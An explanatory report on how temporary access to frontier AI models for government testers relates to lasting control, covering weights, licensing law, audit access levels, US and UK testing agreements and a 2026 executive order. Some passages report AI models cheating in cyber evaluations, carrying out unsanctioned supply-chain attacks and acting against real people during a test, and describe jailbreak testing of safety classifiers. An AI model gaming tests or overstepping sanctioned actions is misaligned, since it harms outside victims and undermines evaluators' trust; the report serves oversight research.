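# Temporary Testing Access and Lasting Control of Frontier AI Models

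## What it means to use, inspect, copy or control a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, but many other people need to work with them. Government institutes test them for dangerous abilities, and independent auditors check developers' safety claims. Security teams use them to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and ordinary customers use them for everyday work. Most of these users get access for a set purpose or a set time, and the developer expects to keep control of the model during and after that use. Whether it does depends largely on what the users received. Access can mean a password to a service, which the developer can cancel, or a file on a disk, which the user may still have after the agreed access ends.

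### Weights, APIs and hosts

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes a weights file as a long series of entries that fix, for instance, the values in the fifth matrix of the model's third layer. A training program adjusts these billions of values automatically as it works through a vast body of data. A computer can copy the resulting file like any other. Anyone who has the file, software to read it and enough computing power can run the model.

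Training is the expensive part. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights lie in a processor's memory, puts the cost at months of engineering and computing budgets in the millions of dollars. A competitor who obtained the finished weights could then reuse the model, alter it or sell its services at negligible marginal cost. (That leaves out the hardware, which for a frontier model is a serious expense, though one that a large company or a government can meet.)

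Most users never receive the model file. They have access through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a computer that the developer or its host controls. The model runs there, and the computer sends back the answer. A host is a company, usually a cloud provider, that runs the model on its own machines, so it also holds the model. The developer typically gives each API user a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Once the developer cancels the key, the server refuses further requests, and the user has no copy to run. Access can also end automatically. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to temporary accounts that disable themselves, a safeguard that other industries already use with auditors.

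A developer normally cannot switch off a copy of the weights. The copy runs on the user's machine without contacting the developer, so it still works after permission to use it ends. In 2023, Meta tried to recall its Llama weights by sending takedown notices under US copyright law to unofficial repositories that hosted them. Henderson and Lemley recount that the company eventually gave up because the copies kept multiplying and some recipients contested the notices.

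### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the file. Shevlane (2022) set out the idea in *Structured Access*, when AI developers were mostly debating which models, code and descriptions to publish. He pointed out that a model is both a piece of information and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to approved users through an API in 2020.

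Shevlane argues that sharing information is a poor way to control what people do with it, because the giver cannot take it back and recipients can easily pass it on. Sharing only part of it does not help much either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot.

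Structured access requires what Shevlane calls use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures around it, such as vetting, monitoring and quotas. But a user who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. These controls are easier to maintain when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Shevlane considered copies that run on the user's hardware, with encrypted weights or a licence key that expires, but judged them less secure. The developer also has no direct way to monitor how such copies are used. Sometimes, though, the model has to run locally. His example was the self-driving car, which cannot rely on a good connection. An agency that wants to test a model on a network cut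 off from the internet has a similar problem.

Shevlane acknowledges that this approach concentrates power in developers, who have a commercial interest in deciding who gets what access. He suggested that governments could set standards for access or require developers to admit outside researchers. The success of this remedy depends on the rules governments write, and in 2022 it was mostly a proposal. For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that needs varied greatly between fields and recommended a "research API" that would give each researcher the least access sufficient for their work.

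### Ownership in pieces

To ask who "owns" a model is usually to ask several questions at once. It helps to split ownership into separate rights:

- to run the model, which means sending it inputs and receiving outputs;
- to inspect its internals while it runs;
- to modify it, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples;
- to copy it;
- to admit others to its use;
- to withdraw it, so that somebody else can no longer run it.

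A person or company often has some of these powers over a model without the others. An ordinary API customer may only run the model. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API, so those customers could modify a model they could not copy. A cloud host has a copy on its machines, but its contract may let it use that copy only to serve the developer's customers.

Shevlane borrows the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something oneself and a power over what others do. People who download a model's weights gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. The developer has lost most of its power over how people use the model.

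What a person is permitted to do with a model can also differ from what they are able to do. Someone who has the model file can copy it and give it away even if the contract forbids it, so in practice anyone who can copy a model can also give others access. Conversely, a developer can still have a formal right to withdraw access long after losing any means to exercise it.

### Licence, transfer and the law behind them

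A licence is permission to use something that someone else still owns. A transfer moves the rights to a new owner, and the previous owner keeps only what the contract reserves. A tester with a 30-day licence has no right to run the model on day 31, but one who bought the model outright could keep running it, and the seller would have no right to object. One contract can license one thing and transfer another. OpenAI's consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quoted them in 2024, transferred to the user all of OpenAI's "right, title, and interest, if any" in the model's outputs, but gave the user only permission to use the model itself.

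A licence also presupposes that the developer holds some right it can license. For ordinary software that right is copyright, and a user who breaks a condition of the licence can be liable for infringement. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights. The US Copyright Office asks whether a human exercised creative control over a work and actually formed its elements, and in training people choose the data and methods while an automated process sets the numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is arguably all that weights are. The best argument for protecting weights is an analogy to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Courts protect object code although people cannot readily read it, and someone who takes a model's weights copies every number just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation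 of a program that a person wrote. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is a scholarly argument rather than a ruling, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent.

European law has a separate right in databases, which might seem a better fit for a file of numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* questions whether weights meet the requirement of a "systematic or methodical arrangement", but adds that the EU's court has since interpreted "database" more broadly and accepted that a topographical map can be one.

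Another dispute is whether a model's weights count as a copy of any parts of books that the model has memorised from its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that if they do, merely downloading the weights to a company's server would infringe copyright. A tester who takes a copy of the weights therefore runs a legal risk that an API user avoids.

The remaining legal protections are mostly trade secrecy and contract. Chambers' practitioner guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* places model weights under trade secret law, and the law firm Dreyfus (2026) also considers trade secrecy the most coherent protection for them. But an owner who sues over a disclosed secret must show reasonable precautions against disclosure, as *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) explained. A developer that shares its weights carelessly therefore weakens its own case,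 and the terms of even a short test may later become evidence.

Contracts also have limits. They bind only the parties who agreed to them, so a stranger who picks up a leaked copy has not breached one. Henderson and Lemley warn that some American courts will not enforce a contract term that forbids copying that copyright law permits. As far as they knew when they wrote in 2024, no developer had yet gone to court over its terms of use, and the only sanctions had been suspended accounts.

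In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against the company behind a rival photo app. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court rejected copyright in Douyin's image-transformation model but protected it under unfair-competition law. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025), the court treated the model's structure and parameters, refined through long training, as a competitive advantage that the defendant had taken directly. The parties were competitors selling similar photo effects, and it is far from clear that the reasoning would apply to a tester who quietly kept a copy and sold nothing.

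### Black box, grey box, white box

Evaluators, the outside bodies that test a model's capabilities or safeguards, have their own terms for kinds of access, for which the usual reference is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the inner workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the full system: the weights, the activations (intermediate values that the model computes as it runs), the gradients (which measure how small changes would affect the result) and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results, but does not by itself allow the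 evaluator to query the model.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views, to show why the type of access matters. An evaluator with black-box access can try thousands of conversations, find no pandering and still not know whether the model would pander in the next one. With white-box access, the evaluator can look for traces of the user's politics in the model's internal state. If a classifier cannot predict from that state whether the user is conservative or liberal, the evidence against this kind of sycophancy is much stronger. Fine-tuning is useful for a similar reason, because it can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show.

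Casper and colleagues think evaluators can inspect a model thoroughly without being given its weights. Under what they call "de facto" white-box access, evaluators run any analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison, this permits every technique that white-box access permits, except copying. Later proposals for secure enclaves (sealed computing environments) and graded access levels have the same aim.

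However, inspecting a model can also make it easier to copy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to reproducing the system from scratch. Charnock and colleagues note that the word probabilities from grey-box access can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Casper and colleagues call a ban on sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient. Sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, while certain products of weights and activations might let a clever tester reconstruct the rest.

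Authors also define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues allow black-box access to include the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this as grey-box access. It also puts training data under white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put it under outside-the-box access. The term "grey-box access" is therefore rather vague in a contract. Brundage and colleagues also list separate types of access, including sampling, fine-tuning, internals, weights and versions of the model with minimal safeguards. A list like this is safer to write into an agreement.

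### Two testers on day 31

Suppose two evaluators each have 30 days to test how much the same model would help someone break into computer networks. One receives an API key. The other receives a copy of the weights and runs it on its own servers. Both permissions end at midnight on day 30. The table shows what each evaluator can do the next morning, whether or not the contract allows it.

| On day 31 | Tester with the API key | Tester with the weights |
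|---|---|---|
| Run the model | No, the server rejects the key | Yes |
| Repeat a test that somebody disputes | Only if the developer renews access | Yes |
| Inspect the internals | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model, for instance to remove its refusals | No | Yes |
| Copy the model and pass it on | No | Yes |
| Read saved outputs, logs and test results | Yes | Yes |
| Use what the staff learned, such as prompts that defeat the safeguards | Yes | Yes |

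The API tester has revocable access, which someone else can end, but keeps the model's outputs, and this retained material can itself be sensitive. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on publicly available models from four leading US developers. In response to plain questions with no tricks, every model produced information in at least one category of weapons and defence equipment that would likely count as controlled technical data under US arms-export rules. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. Users keep such answers after their API key is revoked, and outputs in large enough numbers can also be used to train another model, a technique known as distillation.

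Revoking access also disadvantages the tester. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication depends on stable access to the same model. An evaluator whose key has expired cannot rerun a test when the developer disputes the result.

The second tester's contract could require it to delete the weights on day 30. This would give the developer a claim for breach of contract if the tester kept them, subject to the doubts above, and help show that the developer took the reasonable precautions trade secret law requires. An honest institution would also know exactly what to do, which in practice may matter more than the threat of a lawsuit. If the tester complies, most of the entries in its column change from yes to no.

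But the tester makes that change, and the developer has to trust that it was done. The developer can't see a backup made on day 12, and a signed certificate of deletion is only another statement from the party that promised to delete. Brundage and colleagues describe a "completeness problem" in auditing AI companies, where the hard part, at high levels of assurance, is confirming that nothing material has been left out. Proving that no copy exists is a similar problem. A carelessly written clause may also fail to cover the fine-tuned versions that the tester made, which are separate files. And if a thief took the weights on day 20, deleting the tester's copy on day 30 doesn't remove the thief's. The developer could require that the weights stay on machines it can lock, but then the second tester is, for most purposes, in the same position as the first.

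Real arrangements mix features of both, and the word "temporary" in a contract or a press release does not show which features they have. Six questions do most of the sorting:

1. Who holds the weights: the developer, a host, the user, or anyone who cared to download them?
2. For what purpose may the user work with the model?
3. For how long, and does the access lapse by itself or only when somebody acts?
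4. What does the user retain afterwards?
5. Who can end the access, and can they do it alone or only with the user's cooperation?
6. Who checks that the user kept to the terms, and what are they able to see?

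## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test frontier models for their governments. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily let both institutes test unreleased models, under agreements that presumably settle most of the six questions above. The institutes and the companies have announced a fair amount about what the testers receive and do, but much less about what the testers keep.

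### The American agreements

The US line began on 29 August 2024, when CAISI still had its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agency announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. (Some later accounts date these agreements to 2025, perhaps because NIST (2025) published an update on the work that September.)

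Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the new agreements went further by letting the government review the models. The agreements were still fairly weak. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes them as not legally binding, so a company that stopped sending models would probably have faced no legal penalty.

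In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, a change Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work stayed much the same, and it still measures how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed as of May 2026.

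On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", but nobody has said which clauses changed.

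Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and do related research. Developers also often give it versions with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have written one. Testers concerned with national security want to measure that underlying ability because someone who stole the weights or got around the refusals could use it.

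The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST does not explain why, but a realistic test of whether a model could help attack a sensitive network may have to include details of such a network. Classified networks are usually cut off from the public internet, so a machine inside must hold a copy of the weights. That machine could belong to the government or to a cloud provider with security clearance that hosts the model for the developer. If the government holds the copy, CAISI is in much the same position as the tester with the weights on day 31. It is unclear from the public announcements who holds the copy, and this may be the most important open question about the American agreements.

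By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST gives this figure right after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and doesn't break it down. The figure could include several evaluations of one model, and we can't tell from it how many took place early enough to affect a release.

### The British memoranda

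By February 2024, about six months before the first US agreements, the UK's AISI reported that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. According to AISI's account of its early lessons, in its first year it chose systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day.

AISI's access rests on several separate documents. The UK government has broad memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and AISI says all of them include commitments to work with the institute. A December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind covers shared data, joint publications and work on alignment. On 5 May 2026, the day of CAISI's announcement, AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft, which includes evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

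A commitment to "work with" an institute does not by itself oblige a company to provide a particular model by a particular date. In practice, though, AISI has had very good access. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release.

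### A test from access to feedback

One test programme is public in unusual detail because the developer and the testers both wrote about it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that try to detect and stop jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce what its safeguards should block). The institutes tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them, and continued testing afterwards.

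Anthropic first gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, along with versions of the models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also supplied "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual trained refusals, so the testers could measure what the model could do and judge how harmful its answers were.

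Anthropic also gave the institutes details of the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities, and its content policies, down to specific prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores directly and use them to adjust their next attempt. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this combines grey-box access with a lot of outside-the-box information. Anthropic does not mention giving either institute the weights.

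The testers found a range of weaknesses, including a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different harmful requests. They reported their findings to Anthropic's engineers, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic says it restructured the safeguards because a narrow patch would have left the system open to similar attacks. It then made newer versions available for testing.

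The work lasted about a year, but the start and end dates of individual rounds are not public. Time frames for outside testing in general have ranged from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days, and some reviewers get no access before release. In its account, Anthropic describes problems that it chose to disclose and says it has dealt with. AISI confirms the main point about access, that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither account shows how often the attacks succeeded or whether the testers raised concerns that Anthropic rejected.

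Anthropic can switch off the unprotected models, but the testers' notes on how the safeguards work and how to bypass them would remain useful to an attacker as long as the product used a similar design.

### What reaches the public, and when

The two institutes' evaluation of OpenAI's o1, an ordinary capability test, shows how publication can lag behind release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises a joint exercise carried out before OpenAI released the model on 5 December 2024. In its system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI acknowledged that the institutes had evaluated "a version of" o1 but left out their results. AISI published its post on the evaluation on 18 December. For almost two weeks, someone deciding whether to use o1 could learn that two governments had tested it but not what they had found.

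The words "a version of" also matter because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, and a finding about an earlier version may not hold for the final one. The joint technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) specifies which models the institutes evaluated and describes the limits of the results.

Some published findings are unflattering to the developer. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The simulation results don't measure how often Astra attacks real targets.

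Governments also use the results for purposes other than helping the developer, such as warning businesses, and a developer cannot retract those warnings by later ending access. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, written a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers told companies that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. They added that frontier cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

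The terms of access can affect the findings. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A developer that allows two weeks of testing with a tight limit on queries may therefore get a more reassuring result than it would from two months of testing on the same model. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers need enough access to read the records of what a model did, because a score alone may not show that it cheated.

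### When the tested model acts on the outside world

During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in an incident report, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. It also described new security measures for its testing environment and the work that remained.

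In this incident, AISI was using the model for the agreed purpose, and presumably within the agreed time, when the model reached people who had not agreed to anything. AISI had not kept a model it should have returned. Revocable access helps only if someone notices the problem and cuts off the agents. To its credit, AISI identified the incident itself and made it public, but everyone else depended on it to check its own work. It is not public whether AISI's agreement with Anthropic specifies who must report such an incident, how quickly, or who pays for the damage.

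### What is known about retention, deletion, sharing and expiry

Neither institute appears to have published the detailed terms under which it tests any company's models. The table shows what was public by late October 2026.

| Term | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit during a test | Not public, including for classified tests | Not public |
| Permitted purposes | Evaluation before and after release, and related research | Evaluation, safeguard testing and joint research |
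| Expiry of a tester's access | Not public | Not public |
| Retention of outputs, logs and company documents | Not public | Not public |
| Deletion, and proof of deletion | Not public | Not public |
| Onward sharing | Evaluators from across the US government may take part | A 2024 agreement with the US institute includes sharing model access; limits not public |
| Ending the arrangement | Participation is voluntary; notice terms not public | Participation is voluntary; notice terms not public |
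| Outside checks on the institute | Not public | Not public; AISI disclosed its own 2026 incident |

The agreements may well contain careful clauses on all of this. Companies that guard their models closely would probably ask for them, and parts of a testing agreement have to stay secret to protect the tests. But publishing a general rule on whether testers delete company documents after six months would be of little help to an attacker. Without a published rule, outsiders have to trust that the developer can actually end the "access" described in these announcements.

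Onward sharing is the one subject on which the institutes have said something useful, and it shows that "CAISI has access" is rather too narrow a description. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may join the tests. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials that CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. A developer may therefore sign with a small measurement office and find defence or intelligence specialists among the people testing its model. NIST does not say whether the developer can refuse a particular agency, or whether officials may use what they learn for anything other than the evaluation. (An agency that wants to rely on the model in its own work needs a different sort of agreement, usually a procurement contract.)

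The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share model access, according to AISI. It is unclear whether the agreement lets one institute give the other access to a developer's model without asking the developer. In 2026 the White House tried to control this sharing by approaching the developers directly.

### The dispute over who tests first

In early September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before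 its release.

On 24 September, Politico's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Both officials were anonymous, and no text of the request has been published.

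It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says only that the company "appears" to have followed it. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. On that wording, AISI was one of many foreign bodies left out, so Anthropic may not have made a separate decision about the institute. There is no public example of OpenAI withholding a model because of the request.

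The White House's argument has some merit, because if a new model can find flaws that no one has fixed, a government has reason to check its own systems before more people can use the model. But a model may be released only a few weeks after it is finished. If the US government uses most of that time, AISI may be able to test the model only after launch, when its findings can no longer change the release. The American testers would also lose a second opinion from an institute that has worked with them since at least the o1 evaluation.

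On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, which relies on the Telegraph; representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, also citing the Telegraph, adds that the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. LBC calls the original measure a "ban", but other outlets describe a request, and no order specifically against testing by AISI is public.

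### Who controls permission to test

The developer formally decides whether AISI may test its model, since the developer holds the weights or chooses the host, and the testing agreements are voluntary. If Politico's account is right, however, the White House influenced that decision without being a party to any agreement between AISI and the company, and apparently without issuing an order.

Developers had reasons to take such a request seriously. Earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In June, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the same White House office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays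 a CNBC report that the government had also begun to approve the companies' lists of trusted partners, a process the White House described as voluntary. A company that has seen a government use compulsory powers may comply with a request from the same government even if it doubts that the request has legal force. This is an inference about motive, since neither company has publicly explained its reasoning, but it fits the events better than the idea that the developers were simply free to choose.

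Britain had much less to bargain with. It could lobby Washington, which it seems to have done successfully, or appeal to the companies. It could also test models with open weights, since no developer or foreign government can prevent this by withholding access. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. To test a closed American model, AISI still needs the developer's consent and, in practice, Washington's tolerance, even after the reported reversal.

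The White House has also asked more formally to see the most capable models early, through the voluntary 30-day preview under Executive Order 14409.

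## The 30-day government preview under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. Section 3 of the order invites developers to let the US government use their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them. Participation is formally voluntary. Most of the practical terms are in a separate framework, which the White House says it finished by the 1 August deadline but has not published.

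### How section 3 works

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a procedure with these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's abilities in cyber operations. They also choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
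2. A developer with a model under development may ask the government whether it is covered.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and is part of the Department of War, makes the determination. The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others.
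4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early, chiefly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

The third step is ambiguous because the NSA director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* interprets it as giving the director final authority over which models qualify. Either way, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency decides, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST, which houses CAISI, is only consulted through the Commerce Department. Officials share benchmark results with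 developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

Under the order's text, the government preview lasts up to 30 days before a model's release to *other trusted partners*. News reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait longer. Release has three stages (government, partners, public), and the order puts a time limit only on the first. Because the limit is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer five days and still be within the terms.

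The 30-day period was a compromise. The draft that circulated in May allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He later signed the 30-day version without a ceremony.

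Even so, the order goes further in one respect than Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded. It asks developers to hand over their models, though it does not require them to. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that Biden's order required some developers to notify the government before training and to share safety test results, but did not encourage them to hand over the models themselves.

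### What the government may do with a model, and keep

A single phrase sets the conditions on the government's access, which is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access, such as a government tester, will steal or leak the model. The word "use" probably matters most for lasting control, because a limit on use would determine whether an agency that receives a model for evaluation may also use it for other purposes.

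The order does not set that limit, and agencies have reasons to want both testing access and continued use. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Those staff may want to keep using a model they receive for a 30-day preview.

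The order also does not define "access." It could mean an API key or a copy of the weights on a government machine, and only the copy would outlast the 30 days. According to Mondaq, officials still had to work out the safeguards for weights and trade secrets when implementing the order. Section 3 does not mention returning or deleting anything.

Even without the weights, the government could retain a good deal of information about the models. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results (what testers found when they attacked the model). It warns that collecting these details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

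Section 5 of the order contains a standard disclaimer that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer whose secrets leaked would therefore need a signed agreement with the agency, or some other law, to sue over a breach of the confidentiality conditions. It is not public whether any developer has such an agreement for the preview.

### The unpublished framework

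On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

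White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Forlini's sources described the text as a current draft, so it may not have been final. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days later that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of them were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself.

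What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
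- "Employees would be limited from accessing models."
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Companies should submit a version close to release, not an early one.

The first item doesn't quite match the order, which defines coverage by cyber ability alone and doesn't mention whether a model is open or closed. The classified benchmark may still determine what counts as a national security risk, with the closed-source condition further limiting which models are covered.

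The line about employees is also ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, whose use of the model would then be limited while the government examined it. This would be a surprisingly strong control, because companies often use unreleased models internally and few governance proposals have dealt with that. But "employees" could also mean government employees, which would make the line an ordinary precaution against insiders. It is also unclear whose building the "high-security environment" would be in. Detailed logs would make it easier to check on the testers, provided that somebody outside the testing team reads them.

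The same Axios report says that the framework excludes open models, and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out. It makes sense not to pretend that a government can recall published weights. Before publication, though, a preview of an open model would be at least as useful as one of a closed model, since the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it if a problem emerges later. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that, as Nolan points out, worry Washington most. (Their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway.)

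American companies that publish weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They face fewer obstacles than their closed-model rivals, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The large companies that have read it can plan a launch around the review, which a smaller competitor can't do.

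The text was still secret a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the things outsiders did not know. There is no public record of a release or revision up to early December. On 3 December the administration met AI companies to set deadlines for safety controls and outside auditors, but those deadlines belong to the separate voluntary accord of September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

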